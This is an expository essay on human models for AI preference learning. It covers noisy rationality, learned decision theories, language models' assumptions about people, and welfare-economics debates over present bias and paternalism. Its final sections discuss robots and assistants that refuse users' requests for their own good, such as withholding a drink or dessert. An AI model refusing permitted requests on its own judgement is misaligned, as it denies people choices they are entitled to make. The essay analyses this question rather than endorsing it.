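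Shah and colleagues concluded that, until such networks improve, systems will need a middle ground between learning everything and relying on known biases. Their comparison slightly understates the case for learning, since the exact planner did very badly when people made random errors. In another way it favours learning, because no real person could supply 8,000 complete policies. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, which is a problem for *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) too.

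### Adapting to one person's habits

A more modest aim is to learn one person's habits while working beside her. In Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative to noisy rationality, from 2022, a person makes a single noisy choice of policy and then keeps to it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution gives higher probability to policies with higher J(π), the average total discounted reward of policy π. The distribution serves as a prior, and the observer updates it by Bayes' rule each time the person acts.

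Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commuter takes her usual route on 90% of days and each of two others on 5%. Route B is the best, so the formula gives a 58% chance that B is her usual route and a 21% chance each for A and C. Before the first day, the observer puts the probability that she will take A at 23%. This rises to 75% after she takes A once and 89% after she takes it two days in a row. If the observer used noisy rationality and knew her rewards, the probability would never change.

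Real tasks have far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes the current state and a set of random numbers, each of which produces a different style of play. The training favoured styles that earn a high reward and differ from one another. It needed only the task and its reward function, with no human data. They then generated thousands of simulated games in these styles and trained a second network to predict each action from the earlier ones in the same game.

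They tested the predictions on recordings of real pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, noisy rationality predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The new model used no human play except the current game, which lasted less than three minutes, but it did almost as well as a network trained to imitate other people in the same kitchen.

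Laidlaw and Dragan also trained AI cooks to work with people, but tested them only with a simulated human partner. Cooks trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with noisy rationality. Surprisingly, cooks that could remember their partner's earlier moves did about as well as cooks that couldn't. Cooks with memory may be harder to train, as Laidlaw and Dragan suggest, or the policy distribution may help by giving cooks practice with many kinds of partner rather than by teaching them to adapt to one.

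An observer that used this model to infer rewards would draw weaker conclusions from repetition. Suppose a woman has a 73% chance of settling on route A if she prefers it and a 27% chance if she prefers B. After she has taken route A for 20 days, an observer that treats each day as a new choice will put the odds that she prefers it at hundreds of millions to one. An observer that assumes she chose once and never varies will keep the odds at 2.7 to one, however many days she takes it. The observer of the smoker would also avoid its extreme confidence after ten cigarettes, but it would still lean towards the wrong answer. The model also assumes that people are usually close to optimal, so it may work badly for people who are not.

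Computing a distribution over policies is hard. In 2024, Lerner offered a state-dependent β as a more tractable way to represent structured errors, but a β for each state does not by itself link a person's current actions to her earlier ones.

### Thousands of gambles

Psychologists have much larger datasets than any assistant could collect from one person. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between two gambles. They used 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset, and looked for the rule that best predicts what proportion of people choose each gamble.

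The researchers fixed only the general form of the formula and let a neural network find the rest. The loosest form let the network use everything about both gambles in any way.

| What the model can learn | Majority choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| A curve for how people value money | 81.41% |
| The same, plus a curve for how they weigh probabilities | 82.33% |
| Any relation between the two gambles and the choice | 84.81% |
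| A mixture of two value curves and two probability curves | 84.15% |

The least constrained model gets 34 more problems right per thousand than the first. The gain is small, but it shows that how people judge one gamble depends on the other, which prospect theory does not allow for.

The last model, called a mixture of theories, is almost as accurate and much easier to understand. It has two value curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that is loss-averse, and two probability curves, one that is a straight line and one that gives too much weight to small chances. A small network takes both gambles as input and sets how much of each curve to use. Because the mix depends on the gambles, a human model that gives everyone a λ of 2.25 in every choice will be wrong about many choices, even if 2.25 is right for some.

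Theories written by researchers predicted choices better than theories learned from data when the dataset was only as large as those in earlier studies. As the data grew, the learned theories became the better predictors. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists may have kept their theories simple because they had too little data to support anything more complex.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

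Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, extended this approach from gambles to many other kinds of experiment. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, covering 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They then used this text to train Centaur, a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. Because Llama was already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, they needed to add only 0.15% to its parameters and train for about five days on one processor.

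Centaur had an average log loss of 0.44 on participants left out of its training, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to what a person did, while Llama gave 56% and the psychologists' models gave 57%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

The comparison probably somewhat overstates Centaur's lead. Each of the psychologists' models had one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur's input included everything the participant had done earlier in the session. Some of its lead may therefore come from adapting to the individual.

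The tests on new experiments are more impressive. The training data included a task told as a story about spaceships. When other researchers retold it with magic carpets, Centaur predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' model did (0.51 against 0.61). The training data had no tasks with three options, but Centaur scored 0.42 on one, compared with 0.98 for the psychologists' model, which was fitted to a similar task with two options, and 1.10 for random guessing. Centaur also improved on Llama in logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of the training.

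Binz and colleagues see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts well but raises theoretical objections to this view, which treats matching people's behaviour as a sign of matching how they think. Binz and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their participants come mostly from Western, educated and rich societies, the data seldom include a person's age or personality, and the experiments mainly concern learning and decision-making.

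### What better predictions add

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted a person's moves after the walls of the grid had changed. Their results illustrate the gap between predicting people and knowing what they want. These are the results for the person who planned perfectly.

| Method | Moves predicted | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
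| The same, starting near rationality | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

A developer who chose the method that best predicted the person's moves would have chosen one that learned almost nothing useful about what she wanted. The method that learned the most was the worst predictor. This may be partly because several moves are often equally good, so an observer can be right about her goal and still guess the wrong move.

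The mixture of theories leaves a similar question open. If it applies the loss-averse curve, it can predict that a woman will refuse a favourable coin toss, but an assistant can't learn from that prediction whether avoiding losses is part of what she wants or a mistake she would like help with.

Accurate predictions are still useful for finding faults in simpler models. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way on an experiment where people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated a rule that people choose the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. This rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

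The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had followed a better expert against the majority. A revised rule that takes a weighted average of the two considerations had a score of 71.7, which is as good as Centaur's, and anyone can read the rule. The same technique would not reveal the medical raters' bias, because noisy rationality already fits their choices.

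### Whether language models expect people to be rational

A language model that helps people has to guess what they want and what they will do, so many AI systems already contain a model of people that nobody designed. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) examined these guesses in five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They gave the language models the gambles from Peterson and colleagues' dataset and asked what a participant would choose.

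When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always picking the gamble that pays more on average. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices, which fell to 0.48 without the step-by-step reasoning. When asked what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave less rational answers that were closer to what people had done.

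Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They showed the models 47 choices that someone had made between sets of sweets and asked them to judge how strongly each choice indicated a preference for a particular sweet. For instance, choosing a sweet over two others is stronger evidence of liking it than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings and at 0.95 with the ranking that follows from noisy rationality and Bayes' rule.

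So people seem to interpret one another as more rational than they are, and the language models do the same. A human rater may therefore find a model's account of someone's motives convincing even when it is wrong. However, nothing about the sweets suggested a bias. When a route past a donut shop suggested temptation, Evans and colleagues' volunteers mentioned it, but this test doesn't show whether a language model would.

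Most of the newer tests examine how language models choose for themselves or when playing a participant, not what they predict about people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models respond more like people in tasks about preferences but often respond rationally in tasks about beliefs. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) also report systematic differences between models and people.

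Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. When the prompt suggested indulgence, such as buying a treat, the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the more expensive product as when the prompt suggested a practical purchase. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced this effect. People shift in the same direction, and the theory tested in the paper is that they do so because they start to care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where the researchers could measure this, both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt. A language model can therefore show a humanlike bias for other reasons, and it may stop resembling people when prices or qualities change.

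Making language models expect less rationality would also be too simple a correction. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared older models, such as GPT-4, with people forecasting a changing series of numbers. The table shows how strongly the models and the people reacted to the latest change.

| Series | Best reaction | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0 | 0.59 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
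| Unstable | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.26 to 0.71 |

The models were closer than people to the best forecast when the series was stable, and further from it when the series was unstable.

None of these newer results shows whether 2026 models still predict that people will maximise their average winnings. A short news item by Priyadarshini, *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, reports a study that found the same kind of error in strategic situations, but a news item is weak evidence.

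### Hand-written and learned models compared

| Human model | Data about people | New situations | What a developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written bias | Enough to fit a few numbers | Wherever people have that bias | The whole formula |
| Learned planner network | 8,000 policies (simulated) | New grids of the same kind | The added assumptions, but not the bias |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | A few minutes of one person's behaviour | New training for each task | The formula, but not why a habit exists |
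| Mixture of theories | Choices in nearly 10,000 problems | New gambles | The curves and when each applies |
| Centaur | About 10.7 million choices | New stories and some new kinds of task | Very little |

An assistant has little data about any one person, which favours models with few parameters. But it can start from a model of many people and adjust it to the individual. Peterson and colleagues did this with the mixture of theories, which predicted individuals' choices with an average squared error of 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. The gain is modest, and the starting model required a very large dataset.

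Hand-written models don't always transfer better. They can fail when a small change in the task alters how people approach it, as in the three-option task. Centaur handled that change, but its training data already included tasks with two options and with more than three. Prospect theory also doesn't cover how people learn or plan, so a developer who needs to predict either has to write another model.

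The hardest advantage of a hand-written model to replace is that a developer can check its assumptions by reading them. Liu and colleagues had to fit 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4-Turbo's predictions about gamblers to find the assumptions behind them, and the mixture of theories fit best. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions often treated people as weighing probabilities correctly, and in other cases ignored the probabilities altogether.

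## When a departure from rationality counts as a mistake

A developer who can read every assumption in a human model still has to decide which of them describe mistakes. Suppose a model correctly gives a woman a present-bias factor b of ½. One assistant could plan her meals with b at ½, as she does when she is about to eat, and another could plan them with b at 1, treating the bias as an error. Both would predict the same behaviour and differ only on what would help her. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that watching her for longer cannot show which assistant is right.

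As an example with invented numbers, suppose she orders salad a week before a lunch, then asks for cake instead at the table. The cake gives her 8 in pleasure immediately and does 6 in harm to her health later. The salad gives her 4 in pleasure and does no later harm. Her γ is 1.

| When she judges | Cake | Salad | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | ½ × (8 − 6) = 1 | ½ × 4 = 2 | Salad |
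| At the table | 8 − ½ × 6 = 5 | 4 | Cake |
| Without the bias (b = 1) | 8 − 6 = 2 | 4 | Salad |

### The planning self and the acting self

Economists who use the long-run criterion go by the last row. They treat present bias as an error and the plan made in advance as the person's real preference, so the cake leaves her worse off by 2. O'Donoghue and Rabin measured procrastinators' losses this way.

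The case for this view is that b distorts her judgement only when one of the rewards is immediate. At any earlier time she ranks the salad first, and after the meal she may well regret the cake. Some people also want binding commitments, as in *Working over Time*, which would be hard to explain if they trusted their future choices.

The usual objection is that a person's earlier plan has no evident authority over her later choice. If a woman locks the cake away on Monday, that shows only what she preferred on Monday. Regret is ambiguous too, because after the meal the pleasure is over and only the drawbacks remain. Someone who judged only by what was still to come would regret every pleasure that had later drawbacks, including those that were worth it. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe both sides of the dispute. Some trust the earlier choice because she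 made it away from the temptation. Others reply that she can appreciate a reward properly only in the moment, and that people think about it too abstractly when they plan.

Plans made in advance can also disagree with one another. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1998 field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Both groups were planning a week ahead, so a supporter of the long-run view needs another reason, such as a rule that people plan best when they aren't hungry, to decide which plan shows what a worker wants.

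Some of the worst procrastination is a mistake by the person's own judgement at every moment. On the first Saturday, the naive woman with a report to write would lose 3 by writing it that day. She eventually writes it on the fourth Saturday, which on the first Saturday she would count as a loss of ½ × 13 = 6.5. On every later Saturday, she would rather have already written it. So at each point she would prefer an early report to what really happens, and she delays only because she wrongly expects to write it the following week. Economists call this test the multi-self Pareto criterion, under which one outcome is better than another if the person judges it better at every moment.

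The naive smoker with a b of 0.7 is in the same position. Even as he lights a cigarette, smoking every day is worth 3.8 to him and trying every day to quit is worth 6.4. An assistant could therefore help him without ranking the preferences he has when planning above those he has when acting. The woman at the table is a harder case because she has no false belief and really prefers the cake.

### Counting only consistent choices

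Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid taking sides. Economists usually say that choices matter because they reveal what a person really wants. Bernheim and Rangel drop this claim and define her welfare by the choices themselves. An option x is better for her than an option y if

x P* y: she never chooses y when x is available

They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, which are features of the situation that may affect her choice but that a planner acting for her treats as irrelevant. Examples are when she chooses, how a menu presents the options, and which option is the default.

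Suppose the menu also offers yesterday's cake, which is stale.

| Options | Choice a week ahead | Choice at the table | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad or fresh cake | Salad | Fresh cake | No verdict |
| Salad or stale cake | Salad | Salad | Salad |
| Fresh or stale cake | Fresh cake | Fresh cake | Fresh cake |
| All three | Salad | Fresh cake | Not the stale cake |

An assistant that follows this rule will never bring her the stale cake, but it has no grounds for choosing between the salad and the fresh cake. Bernheim and Rangel advise planners "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

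The rule never ranks options in a circle. Suppose it ranked x above y, y above z, and z above x. From a menu of all three, the person could not choose y because x is there, z because y is there, or x because z is there. But she has to choose one of them, so the circle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also show that any criterion that ranks more pairs of options will sometimes overrule a choice. For a person whose choices are always consistent, the rule agrees with standard economics.

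The results depend on what the planner counts as part of an option and what he counts as a condition of the choice. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what changes when someone else makes the choice. A car's colour is the same whoever chooses, so it is part of the option, and a planner who has to give her a red car or a green one can ask which she would pick. The moment at which she chooses is a fact about her as the chooser, so it is a condition. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the experience of eating. If she asks for cake because she missed breakfast, that choice concerns lunch when hungry and her other choice concerns lunch when not hungry, so the two needn't conflict. In the snack experiment, however, only the hunger at the time of choosing differed, and by their test that would be a condition.

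A planner who wants to rank more options can leave out some of a person's choices. If the planner leaves out the choices she makes at the table, salad ranks as better for her than cake, and if the planner leaves out those she makes in advance, cake ranks as better. Bernheim and Rangel want a good reason for leaving out a choice, such as that the situation confused or manipulated her. In a later version, as Infante and colleagues describe it, a choice is suspect if the conditions impair someone's ability to take in information, process it or carry out a desired course of action. The first two tests would exclude a choice from a misleading menu. The third would exclude choosing cake at the table only if salad is what she desires, which is the point in dispute.

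Another way to break the tie would be to measure how well her life goes, but Bernheim argues in a separate paper that attempts to infer or measure well-being face serious conceptual difficulties. Asking her wouldn't break the tie either, because she will say salad on Monday and cake at the table. The criterion prevents the assistant from overruling people's consistent choices, but it doesn't resolve many of the cases where bias matters most.

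### The inner rational agent

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned well. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They find it in the work of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who want policies to make people better off by their own judgement. Sunstein and Thaler describe bad decisions as those that people would not have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

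Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker turned the idea into a calculation in 2001. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, whose earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments were inconsistent. They propose fitting prospect theory to the answers and then replacing the patient's loss aversion and distorted probabilities with unbiased values. We can do the same for the woman who refused to toss a coin for a gain of 150 dollars or a loss of 100, which she valued at −24.2. With λ set to 1 and the real probabilities, the value is

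½ × 150^0.88 − ½ × 100^0.88 = 41.1 − 28.8 = 12.3

The corrected version of her accepts the bet. An AI system does much the same if it uses a prospect-theory model of human choice to infer a reward function and then pursues that function without the distortions.

Infante and colleagues object that this method treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell produces the biases, and the agent inside has consistent preferences that deserve respect. Economists assume that the inner agent's reasoning produces these consistent preferences, but nobody has described the agent's psychology or explained how its reasoning does this. In an AI system, the reward function corresponds to the inner agent and the human model corresponds to the shell.

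One example is a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while those who were given the mug first wanted $7.12 to sell it back. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference seems irrational. Anyone who removes loss aversion assumes that $7.12 is too high, but no rule of good reasoning supports that over the view that $3.12 is too low.

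Infante and colleagues also imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake if a cafeteria displays it prominently. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. The position of the cake might still affect what SuperReasoner feels like eating, and if it did, he would have made no error in logic or fact. They conclude that it is wrong to think of context-dependent choices as the result of faulty reasoning.

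Some departures from rationality can still be called mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, many customers fail to pick the cheapest. Calling this a mistake is reasonable because prices rank the options objectively, unlike in the mug and cake examples, and we can safely assume that customers would rather pay less.

One reply is that purification doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, purified preferences are those that would make her attitudes coherent, so no inner agent has to produce them. This answers the complaint about psychology better than the one about mugs, since a student could become coherent by adopting either price.

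The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defended purification in 2012, treats preferences as evidence of well-being and denies that satisfying them is what makes a life go well. The evidence is usually good, because people tend to have reasonable beliefs about what is good for them. An economist can then ignore a choice distorted by inattention or addiction, as a chemist ignores a reading from a faulty thermometer. In *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. But his position needs an idea of well-being that is independent of preferences, and an assistant that had one would serve that idea and not necessarily the user's own judgement.

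AI researchers rarely state which position they hold, but Horter and colleagues do in their work on adjusting β for suspicious ratings. They assume that people have true preferences that bias can hide, and they acknowledge the risk of paternalism. Their defence is that they reinterpret ratings only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence works well for the puzzle about Linda the bank teller, which has a correct answer that raters presumably want to give, just as customers want to pay less. It works less well for matters such as tone. If an experiment finds that raters score an answer higher when they see it first, we still can't tell from it which position reveals the score they really mean.

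### Good use of limited thought

The views so far all compare people with someone who can think without using time or effort. Researchers who study resource rationality ask what a person should do given that thinking takes both. By that standard, many apparent mistakes are sensible shortcuts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends resource rationality as a basis for human models because it suggests which biases to expect, so designers don't have to rely on a list that may be incomplete. The paper cites work that explains habits as a way to avoid the effort of planning, and the tendency to overestimate the probability of extreme events as an efficient way to consider only a few possibilities.

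Suppose a woman has to pick one of two phone contracts. If she compares them, she picks the better one 95% of the time, but the effort is as bad for her as losing 1 unit of value. If she takes the first one on the page, she gets the better one half the time. Comparing therefore gains her 0.45 times the difference in value between the contracts, before subtracting the effort. She should take the first one if she expects them to differ by 1 unit, because comparing would gain her only 0.45, and compare them if she expects a difference of 10 units, because the gain would be 4.5.

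An observer that knows about the shortcut will draw different conclusions from the same choice. Suppose people take the shortcut in 80% of quick decisions and 10% of slow ones, and the observer initially considers each contract equally likely to suit her better.

| What she does | Odds that it suits her better | Odds if she always compared |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the first contract quickly | 1.2 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
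| Takes the first contract after long thought | 6.6 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Takes the second contract | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |

A quick choice of the first contract is almost no evidence of what the person prefers, since the shortcut could explain it. The shortcut can't explain choosing the second, so that choice is strong evidence however quickly the person makes it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise want observers to give more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer.

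How the assistant should respond also depends on whether she made a mistake. If she took the worse contract to save effort, she didn't, and urging her to read more carefully would only waste her time. But the assistant can compare contracts with almost no effort, so it should still find her the better one.

This approach leaves some ambiguity, because if she skips the comparison, the observer learns only that the effort outweighs 0.45 times the difference she expects. She may be very busy, or she may think the contracts are much alike. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, because it limits the ways people could plausibly be making decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted this in their own paper, because explaining biases this way may mean treating them as the best use of limited computation in our ancestors'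 environments, which they think is extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are certain is false. A taste for cake may have helped people who often went hungry, but an assistant can't learn from that what the woman at the table wants now.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that their approach is partly normative. They try to make sense of people as rational, and they link people's preferences to what they would do if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. Few people would object to this in the case of the phone contracts. But someone who reflected more on the cake would probably choose the salad, so the approach may again give authority to the planning self.

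### Agreed standards for a role

More broadly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should stop aiming to satisfy inferred preferences. They argue that people build their preferences from many values, which sometimes don't produce a complete ranking of the options. In one of their examples, someone has to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may keep changing her mind without being biased, because neither option may be better by her own values. An observer that expects a complete ranking would treat her hesitation as an error.

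"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know the best answer. It respects her values, lets them change and doesn't manipulate them, and it may refuse to harm other people.

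In their view, RLHF already works partly in this way. Developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, is harmless, or follows the instructions. They seldom ask what the raters themselves would enjoy. This makes a rater's bias easier to define. If a confident tone leads her to rate an answer as helpful when it gives the wrong dose, she has misapplied the standard, whatever her own preferences are.

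For the lunch, a standard might require the assistant to remind the woman once of Monday's order and then bring whatever she asks for. If she had asked it on Monday to hold her to the plan, another standard could set how much notice she must give to cancel. Either rule would settle which instruction counts without deciding which self is the real one. Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, has taken a similar approach. Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* that Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that each person could agree to.

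The assistant would still need a model of the human. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it has to learn each user's preferences and, as a separate task, how to help given those preferences. They also say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. To apply this to the cake, the assistant would have to know whether she values health more than spontaneity, which is close to the original question. The people who set the standards have biases too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters fail to notice certain kinds of discrimination, systems trained on their judgements will almost certainly do harm, and suggest giving more say to the people most affected.

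They have not tested the proposal against preference inference, and they describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda. They also see nothing wrong with inferring a reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how much quality matters compared with price.

### Overruling people for their own good

Sunstein and Thaler argue that some paternalism is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to display something most prominently, and more people will take whatever that is. An assistant that lists lunch options has the same kind of influence through the order it uses. But listing the salad first is very different from refusing to bring the cake, because the person can still choose the cake.

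*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives examples of robots that refuse. A nurse robot ignores a request for water because another patient is in distress, a robot taxi won't break the law even when nobody is watching, and a third robot refuses a request because the user is an alcoholic. Only the third overrules someone for his own good. The paper assumes that a user can override a machine's objection, so a refusal amounts to a request to think again. This protects the user's autonomy but gives the final say to the acting self, so an alcoholic who wants a drink badly enough will override the robot.

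In their work on RLHF, Horter and colleagues cite their own study, *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?* (2026), which found that in some circumstances people prefer a machine to follow the intent behind an instruction instead of its literal wording. Someone who tells a robot to clear everything off the table into the bin probably doesn't want to lose her plates, so a robot that saves them does what she wants at that moment. But the woman who asks for cake has said exactly what she means, so a preference for robots that follow intentions does not show that she would accept one that held her to Monday's plan.

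An undated poll comes closer to her case. Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink* asked about an alcoholic who orders a drink and about Jack, a stroke patient who tells his care robot to bring him junk food although his doctor has advised a healthy diet. In both cases, the 325 responses depended significantly on who owned the robot. Jack's health and wants are the same whoever owns the robot, so the respondents were judging by more than what he really wanted or what was good for him. They also seem to have cared about whose instructions the robot should follow, which fits the idea of standards for a role. But the poll asked about other people's lapses, and the respondents might have answered differently about a robot that refused to bring them dessert.
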